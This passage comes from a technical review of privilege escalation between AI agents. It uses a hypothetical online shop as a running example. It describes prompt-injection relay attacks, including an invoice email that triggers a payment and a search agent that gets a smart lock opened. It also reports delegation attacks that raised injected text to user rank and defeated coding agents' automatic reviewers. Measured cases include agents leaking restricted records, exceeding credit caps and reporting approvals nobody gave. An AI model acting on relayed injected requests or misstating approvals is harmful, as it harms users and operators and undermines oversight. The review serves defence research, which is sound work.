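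Permission to read a log is often separate from permission to act. Zhu and colleagues advise companies to send audit events from real deployments to an external store. A security analyst who can search that store may be unable to approve a payment or change a policy, and an intruder who steals the analyst's password gets only the analyst's access.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for Log Enumeration* (2025) supports this reply, because it treats log reading as a step intruders take toward a further goal. It advises defenders to watch for unusual access to security logs, especially by users or programs without administrative rights, and to check whether a file export or network transfer follows. The advice assumes that non-administrators sometimes gain access to logs and that catching them is still worthwhile.

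The objection is therefore strongest in small systems where one administrator account controls everything, and weaker where a company gives many people or programs read-only access. If an intruder at the shop stole an analyst's login, they could see that the finance agent issues refunds but could not issue one themselves. They would still have to get a request to the finance agent and have it accepted.

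## How much activity records have been shown to reveal

No one seems to have published a test of how accurately someone can work out agents' privileges from a tool audit log. Nguyen and colleagues asserted in March 2026 that an intruder could do this, but did not measure it. The closest measurements concern the task a group of agents is working on, the personal data that ends up in their tool calls, and the access rules of ordinary software.

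### Recognising a task from network traffic

Someone who can watch the shop's network but cannot read its log can still see which machine contacted which, when, how much data passed and in which direction, even though encryption hides what the agents send each other. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, tested how well those facts identify the task that a group of agents is working on.

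Dangol built a collection of 270 workflows from the official sample agents for A2A. Each agent had one capability and ran unmodified on its own server, using commercial models from OpenAI and Google. An orchestrator combined the agents to perform nine classes of task, with three combinations of agents for each class. A classifier trained on labelled workflows identified the class of other workflows correctly 67% of the time, against 11% for guessing. Its accuracy was 37% when it was given only the first 30% of each workflow.

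Accuracy barely changed when Dangol merged the many small packets of each streamed language model reply into a single observation, which cut the average workflow from 376 messages to 11. The useful clues seem to be which agents take part, in what order, and how much data each returns.

However, the classifier could only recognise workflows it had seen before. Dangol retrained it without some combinations of agents and then tested it on those. Accuracy fell to 18%, and the classifier got every case wrong in seven of the nine classes, even though it had seen the other two combinations for the same class. So an observer who knew what the shop's past refunds looked like on the network could probably spot the next one, but might not recognise a refund that went through a different set of agents.

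Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, found a similar weakness in the traffic between agents and the language models they run on. Teams of two to five agents worked on ten kinds of task, such as coding, bargaining and contract analysis. A classifier identified the kind of task about 85% of the time, against 10% for guessing, without seeing addresses or messages between agents. Given only one agent's traffic, its accuracy was 66.5% when the agents all talked to each other directly and 78% when a central planner coordinated them. Training on one of these layouts and testing on the other reduced accuracy to 52%. All the agents used the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B, so it is unclear how well the results apply to systems that mix several larger models.

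None of these figures measures privilege. An observer who correctly labels some traffic as a refund learns that some agent in the group can pay, but not which one or how much it may pay. Dangol points out that agents and tools often have descriptive names, so a call to a "payments" tool reveals the kind of task. But the classifier in the main test did not have these names, and an observer who did could read them without a classifier.

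*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) comes closer, because its method, AgentPrint, identifies the agent itself from encrypted traffic between the agent and a user. Dangol gives its F1 score as 0.87 out of a maximum of 1, where both missed and false identifications lower the score. Someone who identified a well-known commercial agent this way could look up what it can do, but would still not know which permissions a particular company had given it.

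### Agents compared with ordinary software

Dangol tested whether agents' activity records reveal more than those of other software by comparing them with call records from a real cluster of microservices. Microservices are small programs that together make up many large online services and constantly call one another. Both sets of records had the same number of classes and traces, and the classifier used the same features for both.

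The classifier identified the microservice classes 92% of the time and the agent classes 66% of the time. The difference was larger when it used only the first tenth of each trace, where it identified microservice classes 87% of the time and agent classes 37% of the time.

The two problems may not be equally hard. For the microservices, the class was the service that received the first request, and that service largely determines which calls follow. Each agent task came in three versions with different combinations of agents. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that agents reveal less than other software, but it does count against the idea that they reveal more. Dangol accepts this and argues that agents differ mainly in who can watch them and in what an observer can do with the information.

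### Why one protection was not enough

Dangol also tried two protections on the A2A workflows. With fresh identifiers, an agent uses a new address for every interaction, so an observer cannot link them. With fixed sizes and timing, the system pads every message to a standard length and sends messages on a regular schedule.

| Protection | Classifier's accuracy compared with guessing |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 times |
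| Fresh identifiers | 6.0 times |
| Fixed sizes and timing | 4.2 times |
| Both | 0.5 times |

Fresh identifiers alone had no effect because the agents all sat behind one orchestrator, so their addresses carried little information. Fixed sizes and timing removed more information, but the classifier was reduced to guessing only when Dangol combined the two measures.

A separate test on a live A2A connection shows why. It had six classes of task, so guessing would be right 17% of the time. Dangol gave the classifier one kind of clue at a time:

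- Identifiers alone gave 100% accuracy.
- Timing alone gave 84%.
- The amount of data alone gave 68%.
- The number and order of messages alone gave 45%.

The clues are largely redundant. Removing any one kind from the full set lowered the classifier's score by at most six percentage points, because it could still identify the task from the others.

Dangol puts the same point formally. An observer sees the traffic of one of two workflows and has to say which it was. If the observer is right with probability P, the observer's advantage is:

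advantage = |2P − 1|

An observer's advantage in telling two workflows apart is zero when it can do no better than guess at random. For the best possible observer, the advantage is zero for every pair only if all the workflows produce traffic with the same statistical pattern. Any difference, such as in the number of messages, lets that observer tell some pair apart better than chance.

On the live connection, both protections together still left the classifier at 32%, because a longer task sends more messages however well the system pads them. To reduce the classifier to guessing, Dangol had to make every workflow send the same constant stream of real and dummy messages, which used about 16 times the bandwidth. The anonymity network Tor made workflows 22 times slower and still left the classifier at 98%, because it hides where messages come from but not their size and timing.

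These protections would not protect a tool audit log, which the operator writes in readable form. But the clues in such a log probably overlap too. If the shop removed agents' names from its log, the tool names, times and order numbers would remain.

### Personal data in tool calls and logs

Other researchers have looked at the content of agents' records instead of their outward pattern. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) gave agents tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, along with files of sensitive information. A typical file had 29 sensitive fields, of which the task needed three. For example, an agent that schedules appointments needs a patient's name but not the diagnosis. The researchers counted a leak whenever a field the task did not need appeared where it did not belong.

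The tests of tool inputs and logs used 100 scenarios on each of five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and Mistral Large. Unneeded sensitive data reached tool inputs in 62% of scenarios with GPT-4o-mini, the lowest rate of the five, and in 86% with Llama. The rates for logs were higher. With Claude, sensitive data reached tool inputs in 74% of scenarios and logs in 85%.

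The "logs" in which El Yagoubi and colleagues counted sensitive data are records of the models' written reasoning, which a tool audit log may not contain. The figures for tool inputs are more relevant, since audit logs usually store the arguments of each call. All five models date from 2024, so the rates may differ for current ones.

The main experiment was much larger, with 1,000 scenarios and 4,979 usable runs across the same models. When two agents worked together, sensitive data leaked into the messages between them in 69% of runs and into the final answer in 27%. In 42% of runs, sensitive data appeared in the agents' messages or shared memory but not in the final answer. An attacker made little difference. The agents passed on more than they needed to even in scenarios without one, where the rate for messages was also 69%.

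Most of the detections depend on a language model's judgement that a passage paraphrased a sensitive field, but a human expert who checked 100 of the detected leaks agreed with 94. El Yagoubi and colleagues say that sharing too much inside a system breaks the principle of data minimisation, but breaches confidentiality only if someone unauthorised sees the data.

Researchers built a filter that masked unneeded fields in agents' messages and shared memory. In 120 scenarios, it cut leaks there from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of tasks the agents completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed data the filter had removed. The test did not cover tool inputs or logs.

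These results are about patients and clients, not agents' privileges, but they affect what can be inferred about those privileges from a log. An agent that is careless with personal data makes a stolen log more valuable but less reliable as evidence of permissions. Suppose the shop's finance agent includes a customer's address in a refund call. Someone reading the log might conclude that the finance agent can read customer files, when in fact the records agent had looked up the address and the orchestrator had passed it on.

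Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the original question in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* by using tool call records as evidence. They invented 1,000 people, each with 17 attributes such as citizenship and religion, and had an agent use real MCP tools to carry out four tasks for each person. Language models then tried to infer the attributes from the resulting 67,950 tool calls, without seeing the conversations.

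The default model was right 26.25% of the time, compared with 17.97% when it guessed without any records. Linking one person's four tasks raised the rate to 32.77%. Only 35 of 16,000 guesses at exact names, phone numbers, email addresses and government identifiers were correct.

Nearly all of the useful information was in the content of the calls. Given only the tools' metadata and the order of the calls, the model was right 14.53% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding the calls' arguments raised its accuracy by 13.18 percentage points.

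A log without arguments can still reveal privileges, despite the 14.53% figure. The name of a refund tool points to a privilege, even though the name of a route-planning tool reveals little about its user's religion.

### Reconstructing access rules from logs

Inferring permissions from logs has come closest to being tested in ordinary software, where administrators have a legitimate reason to do it. A company replacing its access control system may find the existing rules hard to extract from program code. The log can then be the best available record of who was allowed to do what.

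In *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014), Xu and Stoller presented what they believed was the first algorithm for deriving attribute-based access rules from an activity log. These rules depend on attributes such as a person's job or department. Each log entry gives a user, a resource, an operation and a time. The algorithm also needs separate data on the attributes of users and resources.

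Because a log shows only the minimum of what somebody may do, Xu and Stoller let the algorithm propose rules that grant some permissions nobody has used yet. It looks for a set of rules with a low total cost:

cost = length of the rules + a × unused permissions granted + b × used permissions left out

The administrator chooses the weights a and b. The algorithm counts unused permissions relative to the number of users, and counts each omitted permission according to how often it appears in the log. A high value of a keeps the rules close to the logged activity. A low value of b lets the algorithm ignore rare entries, which may reflect access that the old system should never have allowed.

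In their worked example, a university's log has three entries: a lecturer adds a score to a course's gradebook, the lecturer reads a score in it, and a teaching assistant adds a score. From these entries and data showing that both people teach the course, the algorithm infers that anyone who teaches a course may add and read scores in its gradebook. This is exactly the university's real rule. It also lets the assistant read scores, although the log has no entry of the assistant doing so.

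Someone reading a log can sometimes infer permissions that an account has never used, provided there are similar accounts to learn from and the reader knows what makes them similar. The example shop has only one agent of each kind, so the reader has no similar agents to generalise from. In a company with fifty refund agents in the same role, the recorded activity of a few might reveal what all fifty can do.

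Xu and Stoller tested the algorithm on small handwritten examples and synthetic policies, and reported that it worked well even when the log covered only a fraction of the permissions. However, *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that no algorithm of this kind produces a completely accurate policy, and that people have to revise the result.

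Administrators need that accuracy, because one wrong rule may let the wrong person in. An intruder looking for one powerful agent can tolerate many mistakes about the others. Dangol makes a similar distinction in the study of A2A traffic, with a measure for an observer who can act on only a limited number of workflows and wants those of one particular class. If p is the share of all workflows that belong to that class, and the observer can pick as many workflows as the class contains, then:

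capture ratio = (share of picks that are correct − p) / (1 − p)

A ratio of 0 means the observer did no better than picking at random, and 1 means every pick was correct. The formula does not include accuracy across all the classes. On the A2A workflows the ratio was 0.63, or about two correct picks in three. If anyone tests inferring privileges from logs, the share of correct answers among the log reader's most confident guesses would probably be a better measure of the danger than average accuracy over every agent.

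### Whether a log would reveal more than traffic

A log may reveal at least as much as network traffic does, since someone reading the shop's log sees "finance agent" and "issue refund" written out. Traffic analysis takes much more work. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find unapproved agents on their computers, it requires a capture point on the network path and trained models for each agent and provider. Even then, the results are only probable and don't identify a particular user.

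But a log may omit some of what traffic contains. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes records of individual calls from records of messages and hand-offs between agents, and a log may have only the first. The shop's log doesn't record messages or hand-offs, so it doesn't show the orchestrator contacting the finance agent. The traffic would show that contact, which is what matters for a relayed request.

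Who can see the records may matter more than what they contain. The shop decides who can read its log, but it has less control over who can watch its traffic once that leaves its own network. Dangol considers this the real difference from microservices, whose traffic usually stays inside one company, where only the operator can watch it. Agents from different companies contact each other over public networks. Dangol examined 1,424 remote addresses in the public MCP registry and found that three providers, Cloudflare, Amazon and Google, carried the traffic for 75% of them. Each provider sees only the traffic that arrives at the servers behind it, but it doesn't need the agents' owners to give it access to a log.

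When a company uses somebody else's tools, its traffic can also become a log that someone else holds. A remote MCP server receives the tool name and arguments of every call it handles, and its operator can keep them, as Duan and colleagues point out. In their experiment, the calls that reached a single server revealed nearly as much about users as the full record of a task, with success rates of 24.24% and 26.25% respectively. Information about privileges is likely to be spread less evenly across servers. If the shop used an outside company's server for payments, that company could see which of the shop's accounts issue refunds, however strictly the shop guarded its own log, but it would learn almost nothing about who can read the customer files.

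## How a relayed request gains privileges

In a relay attack, an agent with few permissions receives a request and passes it along the delegation chain to an agent with the access to carry it out. At the shop, a customer writes to the help agent and the finance agent pays. The help agent's permissions never change. This is called "privilege escalation" because the customer brought about an action that neither the customer nor the help agent had permission to perform.

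*EAIR* (2026), a study of risks in companies' multi-agent systems, tests a simple case of this. An assistant for employees can only look people up in a public directory, while a specialist agent can read a person's full record. A requester with few rights asks the assistant for help with a planning task, without asking for private data. The assistant can't open the record, so it has to ask the specialist, and it passes the specialist's written reply back to the requester. If the reply includes private details from the record, the requester receives them too.

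When a relayed request reads data, the answer has to come back, so a system could block either the request or the answer. A system has to block a refund request before it reaches the payment system, because the money is gone once the payment system accepts the call.

An agent with few permissions may still be in charge of others. The shop's orchestrator can't issue a refund itself, but it directs the finance agent, which can. A request can therefore gain privileges as it moves down the hierarchy.

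### The invoice path

Surapani and colleagues trace a hypothetical attack through six steps, from an email inbox to a payment or a data leak. The table shows the payment version and adds what information about the requester the system has lost after each step.

| Step | What happens | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. | The user's limits. The task implies read-only access, but nobody has written that down in a form software can check. |
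| 2 | The orchestrator reads an email that contains text from an untrusted source. | The boundary between the user's words and a stranger's. Both are now text in the same model's input. |
| 3 | The text asks for a payment. | The identity of the real requester. The stranger wants the payment, but the orchestrator is working for the user. |
| 4 | The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent. | The read-only limit, and possibly any mention of the email. |
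| 5 | A payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. | The user and the task. The credential may identify only the software that made the call. |
| 6 | The payment service confirms who the caller is. | Nothing further. The service already has no way to find out that an email caused the payment. |

The email's author starts with no access to the company. The orchestrator treats the request as part of the user's task, and the finance agent has the permissions needed to pay. Even if the user has the right to pay invoices, they authorized the agents only to read them. To refuse the payment, the service would need information about what the user had asked for as well as who the user was.

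The path would break at step 4 if the read-only limit were passed along with the task and the payment tool enforced it, because the tool would then refuse any payment, however convincing the email. Surapani and colleagues also propose that an agent should lose its permission to make changes once it has read untrusted text, until it obtains fresh authorisation. This would suit the invoice task, which needs no changes. But at the shop, every refund that begins in the chat window starts with text from a stranger, so each would need fresh authorisation.

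### A formal definition of escalation

Ji and colleagues describe a system as a set of users, agents, tools and databases. An agent can take two kinds of action:

- A tool call, written (a, t, args), in which agent a calls tool t with the inputs args.
- A message, written (a₁, a₂, msg), in which agent a₁ sends the text msg to agent a₂.

A round of work begins when a user sends a query q to an agent and ends when no agent produces a new action.

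Let T(q) be the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil the query. An agent escalates privileges if it takes any action x such that:

x ∉ T(q)

The inputs count as part of the action, so a refund of £380 is a different action from a refund of £38.

Ji and colleagues demonstrate the attack with a smart lock. A user installs a third-party web browsing application that comes with its own search agent. The system already has a smart-lock agent that can unlock the front door. The search agent's developer has given it instructions that the user can't see. Whenever the user runs a search, the search agent also sends every other agent a request to unlock the door, and the smart-lock agent complies.

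The user's query was a web search, so T(q) contains one action:

| Action | In T(q)? |
|---|---|
| The search agent calls the search tool. | Yes |
| The search agent asks the other agents to unlock the door. | No |
| The smart-lock agent calls the unlocking tool. | No |

Under this definition, the escalation begins with the message, before the lock moves. Both agents count as escalating privileges, although one had malicious instructions and the other did the job its developers built it for. The definition identifies the unwanted actions but not which agent was the deputy.

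Ji and colleagues got the same result with a search agent that wasn't malicious, by placing an instruction in content it retrieved. In another of their examples, a user asks a text-message agent to read a new message, which contains a request to uninstall an app. The agent forwards the request to a settings agent, which tries to carry it out. T(q) contains only reading the message, so forwarding the request and trying to uninstall the app both fall outside it.

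The smart-lock attack also shows that an intruder may have no use for a tool audit log. The system in the original attack broadcasts messages to all agents, so the search agent didn't need to work out where to send its request. The attack also worked on a system where agents message each other directly, where knowing which agent controls the lock would matter more.

### Problems with the minimal set

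Ji and colleagues admit that T(q) is "oracle-defined", meaning they assume an all-knowing judge supplies it, and that defenders often don't know it in advance. This is a serious limitation, because if a company knew exactly which actions each request needed, ordinary software could perform them and there would be much less reason to let an agent plan.

The definition also covers too much. If the shop's help agent searches the help articles twice when one search would have been enough, the second search is outside T(q) and counts as privilege escalation, even though anybody may read the articles. There may also be more than one smallest set. An agent might use either the customer's file or the courier's website to confirm that a parcel is missing, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

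More importantly, the definition can miss a plain abuse of access. If a customer falsely reports a lost parcel and asks for a refund, the refund is necessary to fulfil the request, so it belongs to T(q). The same applies to retrieving somebody else's record for the patient who openly asked Quarkslab's medical assistant for it. Siu and colleagues' conditions would catch the patient's request, because they compare the action with the user's rights, not the user's wishes. The all-knowing judge could rule that T(q) is empty for a forbidden request, but would then be applying access rules that are not part of the definition.

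*Agent-ZTA* (2026), a proposed security model for delegation between agents, uses a different test. Each link in a delegation chain has a scope, the set of operations that one agent may pass to the next. If C₁ to Cₖ are the scopes of the links leading to an agent, then the most that the agent may do through that chain, D, satisfies:

D ⊆ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ

The agent's authority at any moment must stay within D. It may be smaller than D, since a credential can still be valid after some of what it allowed no longer is. The limit also depends on the chain, so the finance agent could have more authority when a manager's request reaches it than when a customer's does.

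Under this test, the second search of the help articles is harmless because it stays within the help agent's scope. Unlocking the door is an escalation if nobody gave the search agent the right to request it. The test works without an all-knowing judge, but somebody has to write a scope for every link. If the shop describes the scope between the orchestrator and the finance agent as "issue refunds", the test won't flag a fraudulent refund.

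In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) tries something in between. Whoever starts a session declares its purpose, the resources and types of action it may involve, and anything it must not touch. This declaration is a rough substitute for T(q). Muruaga tested it by inserting harmful tool calls directly into agents' work, so the results didn't depend on whether an attack deceived the model. The share of destructive calls that got through fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and the share of manipulative ones from 90.5% to 12.1%. But the declaration is only one part of the defence, and with the whole defence running, agents' performance on their assigned tasks was 8.6 percentage points lower in one setting and 13.9 lower in another.

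This seems a more realistic goal than finding the true minimal set. However, whoever makes the declaration still has to predict what an agent will need, and agents are most useful when those needs are hard to predict.

### The receiving agent trusts the message

The invoice path and the smart-lock case look alike from the outside but have different causes. The main problem in the smart-lock case was that the smart-lock agent had no rule about what a search agent may ask for, whether or not it knew that the message came from the search agent.

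Reid and colleagues attribute this kind of trust to training. Developers generally don't train a language model to question the authority of whoever writes its prompt. This is reasonable when the only other party is a user who owns the account, but it leaves an agent poorly prepared for requests from other agents.

A secure connection between the agents only authenticates the caller, so it does not solve the problem. Surapani and colleagues want the receiving agent to apply its own policy before it accepts a task and again before it calls a tool. Reid and colleagues recommend checking permissions at every privileged action, because they may have changed since the task began.

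The check is dependable only if it runs outside the model. Muruaga's example is an instruction such as "always ask before deleting", which other text can override because it is only text in a prompt. For the smart lock, software could refuse to open the door unless the homeowner had asked for it directly. This would block a request relayed from the search agent, whatever that agent wrote. It would also stop a calendar agent from letting in a plumber whose visit the homeowner had arranged, so the homeowner would need a way to approve such cases in advance.

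### The requester's identity gets lost

In the invoice path, the payment service might have refused the request if the request had included its origin. Surapani and colleagues explain that each handoff can shorten or change the context. An orchestrator summarises the user's task and gives part of the summary to another agent, which calls a tool with a credential that doesn't name the user. They cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

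The identity of a value's source can be lost even when agents exchange forms instead of free text. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, one agent records an amount of 500 and notes that it came from the user, but the next agent receives only the number. At the shop, the orchestrator might send the finance agent an order number and "£38" without indicating whether the amount came from the order record or the customer's complaint. A fixed format ensures that the amount is included, but it preserves the source only if it has a field for it.

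The obvious remedy is to keep the requester's identity attached to the request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of defences, calls this identity binding and distinguishes it from limiting the authority each agent receives. Muruaga makes the same distinction about a widely used standard for exchanging access tokens, which can record every party in a delegation chain but does not calculate a smaller set of permissions at each step.

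A complete record of the chain would therefore help the shop find a dishonest customer after a refund, but would not prevent the refund. To prevent it, the customer's identity has to reach a check that can refuse the request. That check needs a record of what each customer is entitled to, which the shop lacks.

### Delegated text rises in rank

Developers train language models to weight instructions by their source. The operator's standing instructions usually rank highest, then the user's messages, then text from files, web pages and other tool results. An agent that finds an instruction in a file should therefore be reluctant to follow it.

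He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, show how delegation can defeat this ranking. When an agent hands a task to another, the surrounding software presents the text to the second agent as a user's message, even if the first agent took it from a file. They write the ranks as:

tool < user < system

Escalation occurs when text arrives with a higher rank than it originally had. The term "privilege escalation" can also refer to this, with "privilege" meaning the rank of an instruction rather than access to tools. Such an attack can succeed even if the second agent has no better tools than the first.

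In one demonstration, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, read an instruction to start a server that would let outsiders run commands. It inspected the server and refused. A second agent running the same model, GPT-5.5, started the server when given the task. The researchers repeated the test with an automatic reviewer, a model that approves or blocks proposed actions. The reviewer recognised the action as high risk but approved it because the user appeared to have explicitly asked for it.

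He and colleagues then tested 13 harmful goals, such as stealing credentials or deleting a database, on six coding agents. They first tried three known attack methods that left the text at its original rank, with up to ten attempts for each. None achieved any goal on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi. One method achieved 7 of the 13 goals on Gemini CLI and one goal each on Qwen Code and OpenCode. On the three products that offer automatic review, every attack failed when the reviewer was on.

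When delegation raised the text to the rank of a user's message, the attacks achieved all 13 goals on all six products, and automatic review did not prevent any of them. The success rate of single attempts ranged from 31.7% on Claude Code to 100% on Codex. Most failed attempts failed before the text had risen in rank. Once it had, the attack worked 97.3% of the time on average.

Rank may not explain all of this difference. The attacks used different wording, and the second agent received a short order without the surrounding material that might have made it suspicious. The reviewer's stated reason is better evidence that rank matters, because it relied on an approval the user never gave. The same problem can occur within a single agent, because scheduled tasks and saved goals can return to it later as user messages. The researchers tested four combinations of product and feature, and all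 13 goals succeeded in each.

At the shop, a relayed request could both gain authority and reach an agent with different permissions. A customer's complaint might look like a user instruction by the time it reaches the finance agent, which can make payments.

He et al. propose no defence, but their definition suggests one. The software could keep each text's original rank when it passes the text on. Surapani et al. likewise want every piece of text to carry a label for its source, and they want a separate check on whether that source has enough authority for the proposed action.

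Labels are harder to apply when an agent rewrites what it has read. The ranking used by He and colleagues has no level for text that a model wrote. If the orchestrator's summary of a complaint had the same rank as the complaint, the finance agent would have reason to ignore almost every legitimate refund request. If the summary had the same rank as a user's message, the attack would still work. The label is therefore probably more useful in a check on the payment than as a guide to what the model should ignore.

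### Permissions pass down with the context

An agent can also gain privileges without relaying a request, when a more privileged agent passes its access down. Nguyen and colleagues describe a supervisor agent with administrator access to a database so that it can delegate work. Its workers may inherit that access and keep it or use it for something else. The researchers also warn that agents may pass access keys to each other in messages or shared conversation history. An attacker who reaches a worker that has the supervisor's access doesn't need to relay a request to the supervisor.

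In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a system to represent what they regard as common practice, in which the main agent receives one broad credential and passes it on unchanged. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 possible actions in the simulated environment. When separate software issued a narrower credential at each handoff, the sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions.

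The size of that improvement is weak evidence about real companies, because the researchers designed the broad credential to work for everything. Their review of existing software is more informative. They found that three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, had no built-in way to confine a sub-agent to its task, and that MCP's authorisation rules provided only a partial way. They tested LangGraph by running it and judged the others from their code or specifications. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this problem.

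Permissions can accumulate even if no agent passes on a credential. The shop's orchestrator has none of the three tools, but it can get other agents to read a customer file and pay a refund, and it sees the results of both. In practice, this gives it much of the combined power of the records and finance agents. Muruaga warns about such combinations. An agent allowed to read confidential documents and send email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission.

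To stop a relayed request from gaining privileges, the system has to narrow permissions at each handoff. In Muruaga's design, software outside the model limits the receiving agent to what both the delegated scope and the agent's role allow. Prohibitions on combining certain actions carry over to every later agent. A worker that needs to summarise one table would receive permission to read that table, but not the supervisor's administrator access.

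This is close to the rule that Felt and colleagues tried on Android. Such a rule would stop every refund that starts in the chat window, unless the shop distinguished permission to issue a refund from permission to pass on a request for one.

### An agent creates a stronger agent

Reid and colleagues describe a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission creates a new agent that has it and gives that agent the task. This is possible only where agents can start other agents, but no existing agent has to accept a misleading request. The platform becomes the deputy, because it uses its own authority to grant permissions that the requesting agent lacks.

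Permission to create agents can therefore give an agent as much power as the most powerful agent the platform will create. If the shop's orchestrator could start new agents and choose their tools, it could create one that issues refunds, despite the "No" under "Issue refunds" in its own row of the permission table. Nguyen and colleagues similarly warn that in systems that base trust on an agent's role, a compromised orchestrator could give a trusted role to a malicious agent if nobody verifies who assigns the roles.

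An agent's creator may also write its standing instructions, which take priority over a user's messages. He et al. tested this with new agents whose instructions came from an attacker. Even when the instructions openly stated the harmful behaviour, the attack succeeded in 55 of 117 combinations of goal, product and permission setting, though it never succeeded on Claude Code.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design for running many agents in which a new agent's permissions can't exceed or outlast those of the agent that created it. Its budget can't exceed what its creator has left. These limits stop a weak agent from creating a stronger one, but a powerful agent can still create others with the same permissions.

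An agent may be competent to use a permission itself but a poor judge of which other agents to trust with it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) therefore suggests a separate limit on which permissions an agent may grant, so an outside verifier might have to approve the transfer. *DelegateGuard* (2026) gives the decision to a monitor outside the model, which checks every proposal to create a new delegate just as it checks a proposal to upload a file or send an email.

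If such a monitor enforced the rule on permissions, the shop's orchestrator could not create an agent with the refund tool, because it doesn't have that tool itself. It also couldn't start a second finance agent during a busy week, so a member of staff would have to.

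## Tests and reported cases of escalation between agents

The risk from these mechanisms depends on how often agents comply with relayed requests. Researchers have measured compliance in simulated companies, and security firms have demonstrated attacks on commercial products. The measured rates range from 0% to 100%, and much of that variation comes from how researchers set up each test.

### A specialist tells an assistant too much

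*EAIR* tested ten models from seven vendors, including GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, as an assistant limited to a public directory. Each model completed nine runs, three each on human resources, finance and security. In each run, an employee asked a planning question, for example about a project's budget, and the assistant had to consult the specialist with access to full records.

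Restricted details reached the employee in 70 of the 90 runs, or 78%. Every model leaked at least once. Four models leaked in all nine of their runs, GPT-5.5 leaked in three and Llama 3.3 70B in one.

Llama's low figure may reflect something other than caution, because a model that often garbles its handoffs will also leak less. In one of its runs, the specialist replied with a fragment of code, and the assistant falsely told the employee that the HR agent had confirmed a colleague's move to another team.

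Specialists disclosed restricted details in 73 runs, and the assistants passed them on in 70 of those. In the 30 human resources runs, the specialists never disclosed a colleague's pay, but 21 answers included performance ratings. The models seem to have withheld what people generally treat as private, without determining what this employee was allowed to see.

A separate language model judged whether each answer contained restricted information. A simple search for telltale phrases gave the same result on 84 of the 90 runs, so the count looks reliable. A search for exact markers planted in the records found only 32 of the 70 leaks, because the agents often paraphrased. A company that scans outgoing messages for exact strings could miss leaks for the same reason.

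The researchers chose conditions that made a leak likely:

- The handoff did not include the employee's identity or permissions.
- The specialist's instructions told it to trust the assistant and to give complete answers.
- The tool for reading records returned every field.
- The restricted fields were relevant to the employee's question.

They left one protection on, a channel for the specialist to ask about the request. Specialists used it in six runs, always after reading the record, and asked only about business matters such as which fiscal year applied. The replies included the employee's identity and permissions anyway, but no specialist used them to limit its answer. However, the tool's description said only that it sent a question to the agent that had delegated the task, which gave the models little indication that it would confirm anyone's permissions.

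*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira) reports eleven case studies from a less artificial setting, in which twenty AI researchers interacted for two weeks with agents that had email accounts, file systems and long-term memory. The cases include agents that followed orders from people who were not their owners. This can happen without one agent relaying a request to another, and case studies cannot show how often it happens.

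### Which protection made the difference

All 90 runs in the main *EAIR* test used the same combination of settings, so they do not show how much each protection would have helped. The researchers instead tested a repair that changed several things at once. Trusted software attached four items to each handoff: the original requester, the person or project being asked about, the fields the requester may see, and the question itself. The software rejected any handoff missing any of these. The researchers also instructed the specialist to return only the permitted fields.

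None of the 20 new runs leaked, but with so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 16%. The runs also used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not among the ten models in this test, so the 78% is not a proper baseline for the repair.

After the repair, software ensured that the list of permitted fields was there, but the specialist model still had to follow it. A tool that returned only those fields would have been a stronger protection.

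The researchers also report that the agents still answered the employee in all 20 runs. They counted an answer as adequate if it contained at least one relevant keyword, which is a lenient standard. In one finance run, the software rejected all three of the assistant's attempts to consult the specialist. The assistant then used the public directory to report that the project's budget allocation was pending and to name the project's owner. This answer was safe and fairly useful, but the specialist contributed nothing to it, so some of the improvement may come from blocking the specialist altogether.

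### Shared limits and invented approvals

A customer can sometimes get more than the rules allow without reaching an agent with more privileges. In another *EAIR* test, five service agents could each credit a customer up to $20 on their own authority, but company policy capped the customer's total at $40 per quarter. A simulated customer asked each agent for compensation and did not volunteer what the others had given. In 47 of 60 runs, the credits totaled more than $40, although each was within the agent's $20 limit.

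In about two-thirds of the runs that exceeded the cap, the agent whose payment broke it already had the earlier total in its input, so a lack of information does not explain most of these cases. The cap appeared only in an employee handbook, and no software enforced it. When the researchers added a check of the customer's running total to the payment function, none of 20 new runs exceeded the cap.

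An auditing agent then found a different problem in some of the repaired runs. The finance agent rejected a request for compensation, and another agent granted it under its own $20 limit. The total stayed below $40, but the customer still received money that the finance agent had refused.

Agents can also report approvals that nobody gave. In another test, a finance manager's tentative support for an 18% discount passed through six roles, from a first summary to an email to the customer. Only the pricing committee could approve the discount, and it had not seen the request. In 38 of 150 runs, the email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

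The error usually began early, with 137 of 146 first summaries dropping the manager's hedging. The decision's status most often changed in the customer database, whose status field had four options and no way to record one manager's personal view. Adding approval fields to the database did not help. The email was wrong in 12 of 30 runs with the extra fields and 9 of 30 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Later agents caught many of the errors before they reached the customer.

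If the shop's orchestrator changed "the customer thinks a refund is due" to "refund approved" in the same way, the finance agent would receive what looked like authorization without an attacker having to forge anything.

### Leaks despite access control

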